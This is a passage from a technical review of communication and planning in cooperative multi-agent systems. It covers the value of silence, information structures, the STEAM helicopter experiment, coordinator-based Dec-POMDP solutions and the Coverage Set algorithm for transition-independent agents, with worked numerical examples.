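They also give a numerical example. Agent 1 collects a sample that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the team earns 10 extra points if agent 2 then collects a matching one. Agent 2 plans to collect an A. If agent 1 finds a B and calls, the team's total rises from 2 to 12, so calling is worthwhile whenever it deducts fewer than 10 points. If agent 2 ignores the possibility that agent 1 will call, it expects a total of 7 without asking and 12 with asking. It would therefore ask whenever a call deducts fewer than 5 points, and the team would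 lose those points every time. If agent 2 instead waits for agent 1 to call, the team earns the same from the samples but loses points for a call only half the time.

In a longer mission, each silent step rules out the situations in which the partner would have spoken. An agent that updates its belief correctly assigns those situations zero probability, even if they were likely when the mission began.

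This reasoning assumes that the partner can speak. If agent 1's radio in the two-site example fails one time in ten, agent 2 hears nothing in 73 per cent of cases, and its belief in A after silence is 0.70 / 0.73, or about 0.96. *Silence* (Goren, 2018) studies this problem in networks of computers that work in synchronised rounds and may crash. A crashed computer sends nothing, and neither does a working one with nothing to report. But if at most f computers can crash, silence from f + 1 computers that would each have objected to a problem shows that there is none, since at least one of them must be working. Goren derives conditions under which silence conveys information despite failures, and uses them to design a protocol for agreeing whether to commit a transaction. The protocol finishes in 3 rounds in the common case, whereas the best earlier protocol with equally few messages needed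 a number of rounds proportional to the number of computers.

### Extra information cannot hurt a team

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) calls it well known that extra information cannot hurt a single controller, who can always ignore it. The same holds for a team when a single planner chooses its policies, because the planner can tell every agent to act as before.

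The guarantee covers only the best joint policy, so an agent can still hurt the team by acting on information its partner lacks. Suppose two robots have agreed to meet in a corner, and one discovers that the route there is slow. If it heads for the middle of the grid instead, it may wait there alone, because its partner is still following the original plan.

Extra information can hurt agents with separate interests. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams*, give an example in which two groups each try to guess a random number between 0 and 1, and each group's cost jumps if the other guesses exactly right. When nobody has any information, both groups guess one half and have an expected cost of 1/6. When everyone can see the number, the only stable outcome is that both guess it exactly, and each has a cost of 2. Both groups would be better off if neither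 could see the number, but neither gains by ignoring it alone. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, extra information cannot hurt the player who receives it, though this is harder to prove because a player cannot simply ignore information that its opponent knows it has.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel also answer Varaiya's question of when one information structure is at least as good as another for every task a team might have. David Blackwell answered it for a single decision maker in the early 1950s. He showed that the first structure is at least as good as the second when the decision maker could produce the second's observations by adding noise to the first's, and only then. In a team, each agent must be able to do this from its own observations alone, although the agents may share random numbers that are independent of the state. Otherwise, the second structure does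 better in some task. The theorem covers problems in which the team acts once, or that reduce to that form, under technical conditions on the actions and costs.

Many structures cannot be ranked against each other because each agent must do this alone. In the two-site example, letting agent 2 rather than agent 1 see the good site is neither better nor worse in general, because each arrangement is better for tasks in which only the action of the agent who sees the good site matters.

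### Pooling what everyone knows

Full sharing is the best policy when messages are free, so it sets an upper limit for any other way of combining what the agents know. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies Blackwell's theory to groups of language models that answer multiple-choice questions. A vote or a debate produces its answer from what the individual models know, so the result is at most as informative as their pooled knowledge.

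A vote can lose a lot of information because it ignores how certain each model is. Suppose that two models give answer A a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05, with B as the only alternative. A wins the vote by two to one. If the models' evidence is independent given the right answer, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities should be pooled by multiplying them. This gives about 0.015 for A and 0.192 for B, so the probability that B is right is about 0.93.

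Language models cannot share their training data with each other, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each model's probabilities from its repeated answers and multiply them across models. On six question-answering benchmarks, this did better than the voting and debate methods they compared it with. The multiplication is exact only for independent evidence, so the combined estimate is overconfident when the models' training data overlap. For example, two models that each give answer A a probability of 0.7 would together reach about 0.84, but if both had learned from the same source, the correct figure would still be 0.7.

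### When observations are all the agents need to send

Goldman and Zilberstein showed that no language improves on sending the observations in a Dec-MDP with joint exchanges and equal message costs. The proof is short. The agents' combined observations already determine the state, so a richer message adds nothing, and a shorter message costs the same to send. Commitments about the sender's future actions, instructions to the receiver, and feedback on its performance cannot raise the optimum either.

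Agents also need to send only their latest observation, because earlier ones no longer matter once the team knows the state. If, in addition, each agent's movements and observations are independent of the other's, an agent needs to remember only the last state the team exchanged, its own current state, and the time.

Both results depend on joint full observability, which the tiger problem lacks. There, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left three times in a row would leave out the evidence from the first two if it reported only the last sound.

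The condition of equal costs also often fails. In the search-and-rescue teams that Rezazadeh and colleagues simulate, a drone or robot needs 218 bits to send its position and its scores for 25 nearby cells, but only 18 to report the cell where it has confirmed a survivor. If each bit adds to the cost of a message, a team has good reason to send less than it has observed. Even when costs are equal, the theorem concerns only the best achievable reward. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that a restricted language may make a good plan easier to find, at the risk of missing the best one.

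### When a message is worth nothing

Even an informative message is worth nothing if the receiver would do the same thing without it. In the two-site example, a message that the good site is A changes nothing, since agent 2 is going there anyway. A message that the good site is B is also useless once agent 2 has set off for A and cannot turn back.

If the meeting robots can meet only at their lander and want to do so as soon as possible, each should take its own quickest route, wherever the other is. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that with a single goal and equal action costs, the agents can plan their routes separately. Knowing the partner's position starts to matter when the robots can choose among several meeting places.

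One fact can also be worth different amounts to different teammates. News of a blocked corridor matters to a robot about to enter it, but not to one leaving the building. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* therefore breaks what an agent could send into small pieces and values each piece separately for each receiver.

### Two helicopters and a radar

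In 2002, Pynadath and Tambe measured how much a team loses by following simple rules about when to send a message. In their test problem, two helicopters, an escort and a transport, fly along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, to a destination just beyond. An enemy radar stands at one of positions 1 to 8, each equally likely, and neither pilot knows which. The escort flies one position per step and destroys the radar when it reaches it. The transport would be shot down if it flew at normal height while the radar was working, so it flies very low, at half a position per step. Once it knows the radar is gone, it can climb and double its speed. The team earns a fixed reward for every step that each helicopter spends at the destination.

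The escort's only communication decision is whether to report that it has destroyed the radar. Under the movement rules, a prompt report lets the transport arrive 9 steps earlier if the radar was at position 1 and 5 steps earlier if it was at position 8, with an average of 7 steps over all eight positions. When reports were free and the transport had no chance of seeing the explosion, silence would therefore lose an average of 7 steps' reward. Pynadath and Tambe report a maximum loss of 0.700 for silence, which implies that each step was worth 0.1.

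They varied two quantities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 versions of the problem. One was the cost of the report. The other was observability, λ, which determines how likely the transport is to see for itself that the radar is gone. At a distance d from the radar, the probability is

λ × exp(−d × (1 − λ)).

It is 0 when λ is 0 and 1 when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, a transport two positions away has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the event.

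The experiment compared five rules:

- **Silence.** The escort never reports.
- **Joint intentions.** The escort always reports. This follows Nicholas Jennings's version of joint-intentions theory, in which an agent that learns that a shared goal has been achieved must make sure that the whole team knows.
- **STEAM.** The escort reports if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that the transport will otherwise miss the event, C_mt is the cost of the resulting lack of coordination, and C_c is the cost of the report. Pynadath and Tambe tested a low and a medium value of C_mt.
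- **Locally optimal.** When the escort destroys the radar, it compares the expected reward of reporting at once with that of never reporting, averaging over everything that may have happened and may still happen.
- **Globally optimal.** A computer searches all possible policies, so the escort may also report later.

Tambe introduced STEAM in 1997, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, and tested it on simulated helicopter companies. A "cautious" team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as a "balanced" one to complete the same mission. A "reckless" team sent fewer but got stuck on the way to its battle position, because its members did not send a message that their teammates needed.

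The 2002 study computed expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated flights. The table gives each simple rule's loss compared with the locally optimal rule.

| Rule | Mean loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Joint intentions | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low C_mt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium C_mt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting and never reporting were almost equally bad on average, but in different conditions. Always reporting lost most when the penalty for a report was high and the transport was likely to see the event anyway, while never reporting lost most when the penalty was low and the transport was unlikely to see the event. At the extreme, the team lost 1 point by telling the transport something it already knew. Jennings found in earlier experiments that his rule wasted less effort than silence. Pynadath and Tambe confirmed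 this for many versions of the problem, but found the reverse when the penalty was high and the transport was likely to see the event.

STEAM did better because it could choose between the two according to the conditions, but within any one version of the problem it either always reported or never did, and it lost most near the points where it switched. The locally optimal rule also considered the transport's position. At a cost of 0.7, for example, a report can be worth sending if the radar was near the start, where it saves up to 0.9 points, but not if the radar was at position 8, where it saves at most 0.5. The expected number of reports under this rule therefore fell gradually from one towards zero as the cost rose.

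In many versions of the problem, the locally optimal rule sometimes left the transport uninformed. Under joint-intentions theory this would be a failure of teamwork, but the team earned a higher reward. The results also explained why STEAM had sent too many messages in an earlier and more realistic helicopter system, which its developers had treated as an isolated oddity. With the medium value of C_mt, Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM generally sends too many messages when observability is low and the penalty for sending a message is high.

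The globally optimal rule improved on the locally optimal one by at most 0.120 and by only 0.011 on average, which is worth about a tenth of a step at the destination. Finding the globally optimal rule took more than 150 minutes for each version of the problem, compared with less than 5 seconds for the locally optimal rule. The averages weight all 121 versions equally, and the experiment had only one message and one moment at which to consider sending it. Pynadath and Tambe expected the simple rules to lose more in missions with many such decisions, but did not test this. The locally optimal rule would also become slow in such missions, because its computing time grows exponentially with the horizon.

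The small improvement came from a plan that nobody had programmed. When observability was high, the escort destroyed the radar, waited one step, and watched how far the transport moved. If the transport had advanced a full position, it must have seen the explosion, so the escort sent no report. If it had advanced only half a position, it was still flying low, so the escort sent one.

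## How is the best plan for both speaking and acting computed?

Earlier work often planned messages and actions separately. Chakraborty and Sen (2007), in *Computing effective communication policies in multiagent systems*, describe the usual practice of assuming the best action policy is known and then looking for the best times to communicate. Even this smaller problem is NP-complete, and its solution may not be the best plan for messages and actions together.

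As the site inspection example showed, improving one agent's policy at a time may not find the best joint plan either, and *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) states that the result can be arbitrarily far from it. A planner that chooses all the rules together has less to search if it uses what the agents know in common.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only the team's common information, which is what all the agents know and know that they all know, such as the messages they have exchanged. Anything else an agent knows is its private information.

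The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from the agent's private information to actions. If the coordinator named an action instead, the agent would have to ignore everything it had observed privately. In the two-site example, a prescription for agent 1 might be "beep if the good site is B, otherwise stay silent".

Suppose two agents can both see whether it is sunny or rainy. Each also takes a private reading, high or low, and then picks one of two actions. A local policy must name an action for each of the four combinations of weather and reading, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the team has 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat sun and rain as separate problems, because what the agents would do in the rain has no effect on a sunny day. For each kind of weather, an agent has 2² = 4 prescriptions and the team has 16 pairs, so the coordinator compares only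 32 pairs in all. The private readings do not allow the same split, because neither agent knows the other's reading.

When the team acts over many steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with the following parts:

- The hidden state is the state of the world together with every agent's private information.
- An action is a set of prescriptions, one for each agent.
- An observation is whatever has just become common information.
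- The belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given the common information.

The hidden state and the prescriptions together determine what every agent does, and therefore the expected cost of the step, the probabilities for the next hidden state, and what the agents will share. This is enough to define a POMDP, so existing POMDP methods apply.

Planning for the coordinator doesn't sacrifice performance, because every joint policy has a matching coordinator's plan with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator can reproduce any joint policy by looking at the common information and giving each agent the part of its policy that applies given that information. The agents can also carry out any coordinator's plan without a coordinator. Each agent knows the plan and the common information, so it can work out its own prescription and apply it to its private information.

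An agent can therefore choose its best action from its private information and the coordinator's belief, without the full record of what the team has shared. Nayyar and colleagues point out that changing one agent's policy at a time could not establish this. If the partner's policy used the full record, the agent might need it too, to predict what the partner will do, so both policies must stop using the record together.

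How much the approach helps depends on how much information the agents share. If they share nothing during the mission, then, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the coordinator's belief covers the state and all the agents' full histories. This belief is the occupancy state, so it is just as large.

Nayyar and colleagues assume that a rule fixed in advance determines what the agents share and when. For example, the agents might share everything every ten steps, share everything after a fixed delay, or share only their actions.

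### Two defenders who can pay to talk

*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik, Jain and Nayyar, 2021) lets the agents decide when to share information. The journal version appeared in 2024 as *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*.

In the model, each of two agents sees its own local state exactly and nothing of the other's. At every step, each agent first decides whether to communicate. If either does, they make a joint exchange, which costs the team ρ. Both agents then act. Each local state changes only through that agent's own action and chance, but the cost of a step may depend on both states and both actions. The team minimises its expected total cost, including the cost of exchanges.

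The paper's experiment has two defenders, each responsible for one entity, such as a computer system. An entity is either safe or under attack. In each step, an attack begins on a safe entity with probability p_a, whatever its defender does. Defending an entity under attack ends the attack with probability p_v, and an undefended attack continues. Each step carries a penalty of 20 if at least one entity is under attack, and a further 150 if both defenders defend at once. Each defender knows whether its own entity is under attack but not whether its partner is about to defend.

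### What the agents can forget

Two results make this problem much smaller. The first is that the two agents' local states are independent given the common information. Someone who knew only what the team had shared could not improve a guess about one agent's local state by learning the other's.

The proof follows the agents through one step. Their states are independent at the start. If both stay silent, each has decided based on its own state, so their silence gives information about each state separately but not about how the two are related. If they exchange, both states become common information. Each agent then acts on its own state and the common information, and its state changes independently of the other's. The argument fails if something influences both states. For instance, if one hacker chose which of the two entities to attack, an attack on one would make an attack on the other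 less likely.

Because of this independence, the coordinator can keep one belief for each agent instead of a joint belief. For two robots on a grid of 16 cells, that means 32 probabilities instead of 256.

The second result is that an agent can forget its own past states and actions. Suppose the partner's policy is fixed. The agent's past states don't help it predict its own future, which depends only on its current state and what it does next. By the independence result, they don't help it predict the partner either. The agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose state is its current local state and the common information. This holds for every partner policy, including the best one, so forgetting doesn't reduce the performance the team can achieve. Ten steps after leaving a corner of the grid, a robot may have followed any of almost a million sequences of cells, but a prescription needs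 to cover only the 16 cells where the robot may be now.

### Planning backwards in two phases

The coordinator now makes two choices in each step. Before any communication, it chooses γ₁ and γ₂, which map each agent's local state to 1 (communicate) or 0 (stay silent). After any communication, it chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which map each agent's local state to an action. Sudhakara and colleagues compute both choices by working backwards from the last step, with one equation for each choice.

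Let π₁ and π₂ be the coordinator's beliefs about the two local states. The lowest expected cost from the action phase of step t onwards is

V⁺ₜ(π₁, π₂) = min over λ₁, λ₂ of { E[c(x₁, x₂, λ₁(x₁), λ₂(x₂))] + Vₜ₊₁(π₁′, π₂′) }.

The first term is the expected cost of acting in this step, with x₁ and x₂ drawn from the two beliefs. The second is the expected cost of the rest of the mission, starting from the updated beliefs π₁′ and π₂′. The update for agent i adds up all the ways of reaching a state x′:

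πᵢ′(x′) = Σₓ πᵢ(x) × P(x′ | x, λᵢ(x)).

The lowest expected cost from the communication phase onwards is

Vₜ(π₁, π₂) = min over γ₁, γ₂ of { ρ × P(exchange) + P(silence) × V⁺ₜ(π₁ˢ, π₂ˢ) + Σ P(exchange reveals x₁, x₂) × V⁺ₜ(x₁, x₂) }.

After an exchange, the coordinator knows both states. After silence, it has the beliefs π₁ˢ and π₂ˢ, which exclude every state in which an agent would have spoken:

πᵢˢ(x) = πᵢ(x) / qᵢ if γᵢ(x) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

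Here qᵢ is the total probability of the states in which agent i stays silent. The probability that both stay silent is q₁ × q₂.

Suppose that both entities start out safe and that p_a is 0.3 and p_v is 0.6. One step later, each entity is under attack with probability 0.3. The coordinator could tell both defenders to call an exchange if their entity is under attack, which would cause an exchange with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. But only defender 1 needs this instruction. If defender 1 is silent, its entity must be safe, so defender 2 can fight any attack on its own entity without risking a double defence. The probability of an exchange is then only 0.3, and the team responds to attacks just as well.

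After such a silence, the belief that entity 1 is under attack falls from 0.3 to 0, while the belief about entity 2 stays at 0.3. If defender 2 defends whenever its entity is under attack, the probability that entity 2 is under attack in the next step is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33. The probability for entity 1 returns to 0.3.

The equations automatically account for the value of silence, because they evaluate each γ partly by its effect on later beliefs. They also make the plan easy to carry out. The agents can calculate in advance how the beliefs will change between exchanges, so each defender only has to look up its prescription.

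### Lost messages, gaps and budgets

Sudhakara and colleagues extend the model to exchanges that fail with a fixed probability, without adding extra state. Each agent becomes less likely to learn its partner's state and more likely to learn nothing, and the belief update changes to match. The team incurs the penalty ρ whether or not the exchange succeeds.

This version assumes, however, that both agents learn who tried to communicate even when the states do not arrive. This assumption can matter a great deal, because if a defender calls only when its entity is under attack, the attempt alone reveals the attack. The cost of an exchange may also depend on the local states, in which case ρ(x₁, x₂) replaces ρ in the equation.

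Limits on when and how often the agents may communicate require extra state. Sudhakara and colleagues consider a minimum gap between exchanges, a maximum gap, and a maximum of N exchanges for the mission. The coordinator can count the steps since the last exchange and the number of exchanges so far because every exchange is common information.

The counters restrict the communication prescriptions. If the minimum gap has not passed or the budget has run out, every local state must map to silence. If the maximum gap has passed, every local state must map to an exchange. Otherwise, the coordinator can choose any communication prescription. Forced silence carries no information because the agent would have been silent in every state, so qᵢ is 1 and the belief does not change.

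With a budget, each exchange leaves one fewer for later, so the planner must add the resulting increase in expected future costs to ρ. This can justify silence even when ρ is zero, if the team is likely to need its last exchange more urgently later. The counters make the calculation longer, but not dramatically. A mission of 100 steps with a budget of 10 exchanges has at most 100 × 11 = 1,100 combinations of the two counters at each step.

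A different kind of budget limits the expected total instead of the number in each mission. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, study teams that minimise one expected cost, C, while keeping another, D, below a limit d. They attach a price μ to the second cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and look for policies that minimise

C + μ × (D − d).

The penalty for communicating has to rise if the policy exceeds the communication limit, and can fall if the policy stays comfortably below it.

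Under a limit of this kind, the best plan may have to be random. For example, if one plan uses four exchanges on average, another uses none, and the limit is two, the team can toss a coin before the mission and follow the first plan on heads and the second on tails. The agents must share the result, because with separate coins they would sometimes follow different plans. Randomness also makes the coordinator's problem harder, because a prescription can now assign any probabilities to the actions, so there are infinitely many possible prescriptions.

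### What the defenders gain

Sudhakara and colleagues solved the two-defender problem for several values of ρ using SARSOP, a POMDP solver that keeps upper and lower bounds on the best cost and concentrates on beliefs that a good plan is likely to reach. SARSOP works with one kind of step, so they added a binary variable to the state to show whether the agents are communicating or acting. The computed costs are within 0.001 of the optimum.

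In the first setting, both entities have p_a = 0.3 and p_v = 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.95, so later costs count for less. In the second, entity 1 is attacked often but is easy to defend (p_a = 0.5, p_v = 0.95), while entity 2 is attacked rarely (p_a = 0.1, p_v = 0.6). The discount factor in this setting is 0.99. Without communication, the best expected cost is 120.42 in the first setting and 538.13 in the second.

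| Cost of an exchange | First setting, best plan | First setting, exchange every step | Second setting, best plan | Second setting, exchange every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 105.86 | 452.18 | 452.87 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 116.12 | 459.05 | 502.43 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 126.37 | 465.93 | 552.68 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 146.89 | 479.64 | 653.19 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 187.96 | 504.26 | 854.19 |
| 16 | – | – | 537.86 | 1,256.21 |
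| 32 | – | – | 538.13 | 2,060.23 |

The entry 452.87 appears to be an error. Exchanging at every step is optimal when exchanges are free, so the figure should be 452.18, which fits the rest of the column.

The defenders can achieve the cost of 120.42 in the first setting by taking turns. One may defend only in odd steps and the other only in even steps, so they never defend together, but the response to an attack may be delayed by a step.

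With exchanges, they can respond at once. Each time ρ rises by 1, the cost of exchanging every step goes up by about 10.26, while the cost of the best plan goes up by only about 2.6. The best plan therefore makes about a quarter as many exchanges, with later ones counting for less, and it still handles attacks as well as a team that exchanges every step. (The figure of 10.26 also implies that the solver applied the discount in each phase, so twice per full step. With one discount per step it would be 20.)

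The figures fit a plan like the one in the worked example. In each step, the defender whose entity is less likely to be under attack calls an exchange if that entity is under attack. If it stays silent, the other defender is free to defend. When an exchange reveals two attacks, one defender acts immediately and the other acts in the next step, without needing another exchange.

In the first setting, this selective plan has a lower total cost than taking turns when each exchange costs less than about 5.6. Exchanging at every step is worthwhile only when each exchange costs less than about 1.4. At a cost of 4 per exchange, the best plan lowers the total cost by 4.18 compared with silence, whereas exchanging at every step would raise it by 26.47. At a cost of 8, the best plan is to stay silent.

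In the second setting, communication remains useful at higher communication costs. When the cost is low, the best plan makes only about one-seventh as many exchanges as constant communication would, roughly as expected if the defender of the rarely attacked entity initiated them. As the cost rises, the best plan makes fewer exchanges and accepts worse coordination. At a cost of 16, the option to communicate saves only 0.27, and at 32 it saves nothing.

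These results give the exact trade-off for a very small problem. Each agent has two local states and two actions, so in each phase the coordinator chooses among only 4 prescriptions per agent, or 16 pairs.

### Too many prescriptions

The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of local states. An agent with |X| local states and |A| actions has |A|^|X| action prescriptions and 2^|X| communication prescriptions. A robot on a grid of 16 cells with 5 possible moves has 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, action prescriptions, and two such robots have about 2 × 10²² pairs of action prescriptions. Sudhakara and colleagues note that planning even one step is very hard when local state spaces are large.

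Exchanges shrink the search, because a prescription matters only for states that are still possible. Right after an exchange, each robot is in a known cell, so there are only 25 joint moves to compare. If each robot then tries twice to move in the same direction, it may be in any of three cells, which gives 5³ = 125 relevant prescriptions per robot and 15,625 pairs. The search grows the longer the robots go without another exchange.

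Point-based solvers such as SARSOP examine only some of the possible beliefs, but they still have to choose a prescription at each one. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* makes this step faster for teams that exchange no messages by choosing one agent's rule at a time. With a linear estimate of future rewards, the planner can then pick the best action for each private history separately. The time for one planning update falls from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored estimates.

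However, planning takes more stages, and the occupancy state can still become very large. In a box-pushing test with a horizon of 100, the sequential version of an algorithm reached a reward of 2,366.21 within an hour, compared with 1,895.16 for the version that chose all the agents' rules at once.

Another approach considers only prescriptions of a simple form. Sudhakara and Zhang (2025), in *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains*, apply the coordinator to shops that can pay to share their sales figures. They assume that each shop orders enough stock to reach a target level, so the planner only has to choose a few targets. They also reduce communication to a single yes-or-no choice for all the shops, based on common information. A shop therefore cannot initiate communication in response to a sudden jump in its own sales, although this is the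 kind of private information that makes communication useful.

In a test with two shops, the plan cost 12.8 per period, against 18.1 for never sharing and 12.4 for always sharing. The paper calls the plan optimal, but an optimal plan could not cost more than always sharing, which is one of the available options. The figures are also inconsistent. The team shared 23 times in 100 periods at a price of 2 each, which comes to 0.46 per period, but the table lists 1.2. The test therefore cannot show how much the team lost through the simplifications.

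In some problems, such as the control problems that followed Witsenhausen's result, a nested information structure makes linear rules optimal, so a few numbers describe the whole prescription. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) plans communication and action together for quasi-classical problems of this kind with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

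A planner can also compress the information that prescriptions use. If the 16 cells of the grid become 4 regions, a robot has 5⁴ = 625 action prescriptions instead of 150 billion, but it can no longer act differently in two cells of the same region. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the resulting error in the estimated value at step t to

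(T − t + 1) × (ε + L × δ).

Here ε bounds the error in predicting the next reward, δ bounds the error in predicting the next compressed state, and L measures how strongly the value depends on that state. If ε + L × δ is 0.1 and 20 steps remain, the error is at most 2. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also derives error bounds for compressing the common information. Khan and Subramanian construct compressed states that remain valid when the price μ changes, so a planner can adjust μ to meet a budget without finding a new compression each time.

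## What if the agents' tasks are almost separate?

Two rovers exploring different areas hardly affect each other. Neither can block the other's route or change what the other's instruments show. They form a team only because the value of their combined results differs from the sum of their separate values. Planning for such a team is much easier than solving Dec-POMDPs in general, and it remains easier when the rovers can exchange information at some loss of reward.

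### When an agent can forget its history

A Dec-POMDP has independent transitions if its state splits into two parts, s₁ and s₂, and each part changes only through its own agent's actions and chance:

P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

A problem has independent observations if what each agent observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. The meeting robots satisfy both conditions. Goldman and Zilberstein give two changes that would break these conditions. If the robots can push obstacles, two robots pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides affect each other's movement. If they carry flashlights, one robot's light affects what the other can see.

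Sometimes the agents are independent because of the model's scale. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) describes reconnaissance aircraft on a grid with mile-wide cells, where several aircraft can cross the same cell without getting in each other's way.

In a Dec-MDP with both kinds of independence, each agent knows its own part of the state for certain. Its earlier states don't help it predict its partner, so it needs only its current state and the time. The same is true in the two-defender model of Sudhakara and colleagues, which also assumes independence.

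This makes policies much smaller. On a grid of 16 cells with a horizon of 10, a local policy is a table with at most 160 entries. A policy that depended on the whole sequence of observed cells could need about 73 billion.

Two such tables are short enough to serve as a certificate, and a computer can calculate their expected reward in polynomial time, so the planning problem is in NP rather than NEXP. Becker and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard by translating a team problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied in the 1980s. In that problem, each of two agents sees a random whole number from 1 to N and picks one of M actions, and the penalty depends on both numbers and both actions. Each agent makes only one real decision, so the remaining difficulty does not come from long missions.

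Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured in 2004 that an agent's best policy depends on its entire sequence of observations if the agents' observations are not independent, or if together they do not determine the state. For instance, a robot with a noisy position sensor can use earlier readings to work out where it is. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether a Dec-POMDP with independent transitions and observations has lower complexity than NEXP.

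### What still connects the agents

If the team's reward were the sum of a separate reward for each agent, each agent could solve its own MDP and planning would be in P. The problem stays hard because the reward can depend on what both agents do.

In Becker and colleagues' main example, rovers collect data from sites, and some sites lie on the border between two rovers' areas. A rover earns r points for the data it collects at a site. If two rovers visit the same site, the total may be r because the second set adds nothing, 1.5r because it is half redundant, or 3r because the two sets complement each other.

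Becker and colleagues describe these effects with a list of entries (E₁, E₂, c). The team gets c extra points, or loses them if c is negative, when event E₁ happens to the first agent and event E₂ happens to the second. A half-redundant site has c = −0.5r. The value of a joint policy (π₁, π₂) is

V₁(π₁) + V₂(π₂) + Σₖ cₖ × P(E₁ₖ | π₁) × P(E₂ₖ | π₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected separate rewards and k runs over the list. Multiplying the probabilities is correct because the agents are independent. The formal definition also allows outside conditions that both agents observe, such as the weather, but the product would be wrong if these varied at random. A dust storm could keep both rovers from the same site.

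The formula reduces the second rover's policy to a few numbers, one probability for each entry in the list. The first rover needs to know only these probabilities, however complicated the policy is.

### The Coverage Set algorithm

Becker and colleagues' Coverage Set algorithm uses this to find the best joint policy. Suppose each of two rovers has time for one more site. Each can go to a shared site worth 10 points or to its own site, which is worth 8 in good light and 6 in poor light. The light at each rover's own site is good half the time, independently of the light at the other's. Each rover sees the light at its own site before choosing. If both rovers go to the shared site, the team loses 5 points.

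Let x be the probability that rover 2 goes to the shared site. The table shows the expected reward of each of rover 1's four policies, after subtracting the expected loss from a double visit.

| Policy of rover 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Always go to the shared site | 10 − 5x |
| Go to its own site in good light, the shared site in poor light | 9 − 2.5x |
| Go to its own site in poor light, the shared site in good light | 8 − 2.5x |
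| Always go to its own site | 7 |

The algorithm has three steps:

1. It includes the shared reward in rover 1's own problem. For any given x, rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP in which the shared site is worth 10 − 5x.
2. It finds every policy that is best for some x, which together form the coverage set. At x = 0 the best policy is always to take the shared site, and at x = 1 it is never to take it. The lines for these two policies cross at x = 0.6, where each is worth 7. Solving the MDP there gives a better policy, the second in the table, worth 7.5. Its line crosses the other two at x = 0.4 and x = 0.8, where the algorithm finds nothing better, so it stops. Because all the values are straight lines, no other policy can be better anywhere in between.
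3. It computes rover 2's best reply to each policy in the set and picks the best pair.

If rover 1 always takes the shared site, rover 2 should always take its own, and the team earns 17. If rover 1 bases its choice on the light, as in the second policy, rover 2 should do the same, and the team earns 16.75. Neither rover can improve on 16.75 by changing only its own policy, so a planner that improves one policy at a time could stop there. The Coverage Set algorithm also examines the policy pairs that earn 17.

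The lines become planes above a square when the list has two entries, and surfaces in higher dimensions when it has more. The number of crossing points grows polynomially with the size of the coverage set but exponentially with the number of entries. In larger teams, each agent's search has one dimension for each entry that involves that agent, and all but one of the agents in each entry need a coverage set.

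Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers. Each rover had ten units of time and could collect data at or skip each of five sites. With 50 local states and 2 actions, each rover had 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible policies. They solved each problem with two, three and four half-redundant sites, leaving out any case with more than 600 policies in the coverage set.

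| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average size of coverage set | MDPs solved to prove the set complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 52,468 |

The averages leave out the skipped problems, so the coverage sets grow faster than the table shows. With four shared sites, the fastest problem took about 1.5 seconds to solve and the slowest about 4 hours.

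The algorithm spends most of that time proving that no policy is missing, so stopping early loses little. With four shared sites, it had found the best joint policy after 1,000 crossing points in 88 per cent of problems, and was within 1 per cent of the best value in the others. A full run needed 18 million crossing points on average. These percentages can cover only the problems that the algorithm solved completely, because the best value is unknown for the rest.

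*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) points out that keeping every candidate policy takes a lot of time and memory. Petrik and Zilberstein instead rewrote the problem as a bilinear program, in which the value is linear in either agent's policy when the other's is fixed. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) applies this to two rovers that share some of their experiments. In *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs*, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues look for solutions with a guaranteed limit on the error.

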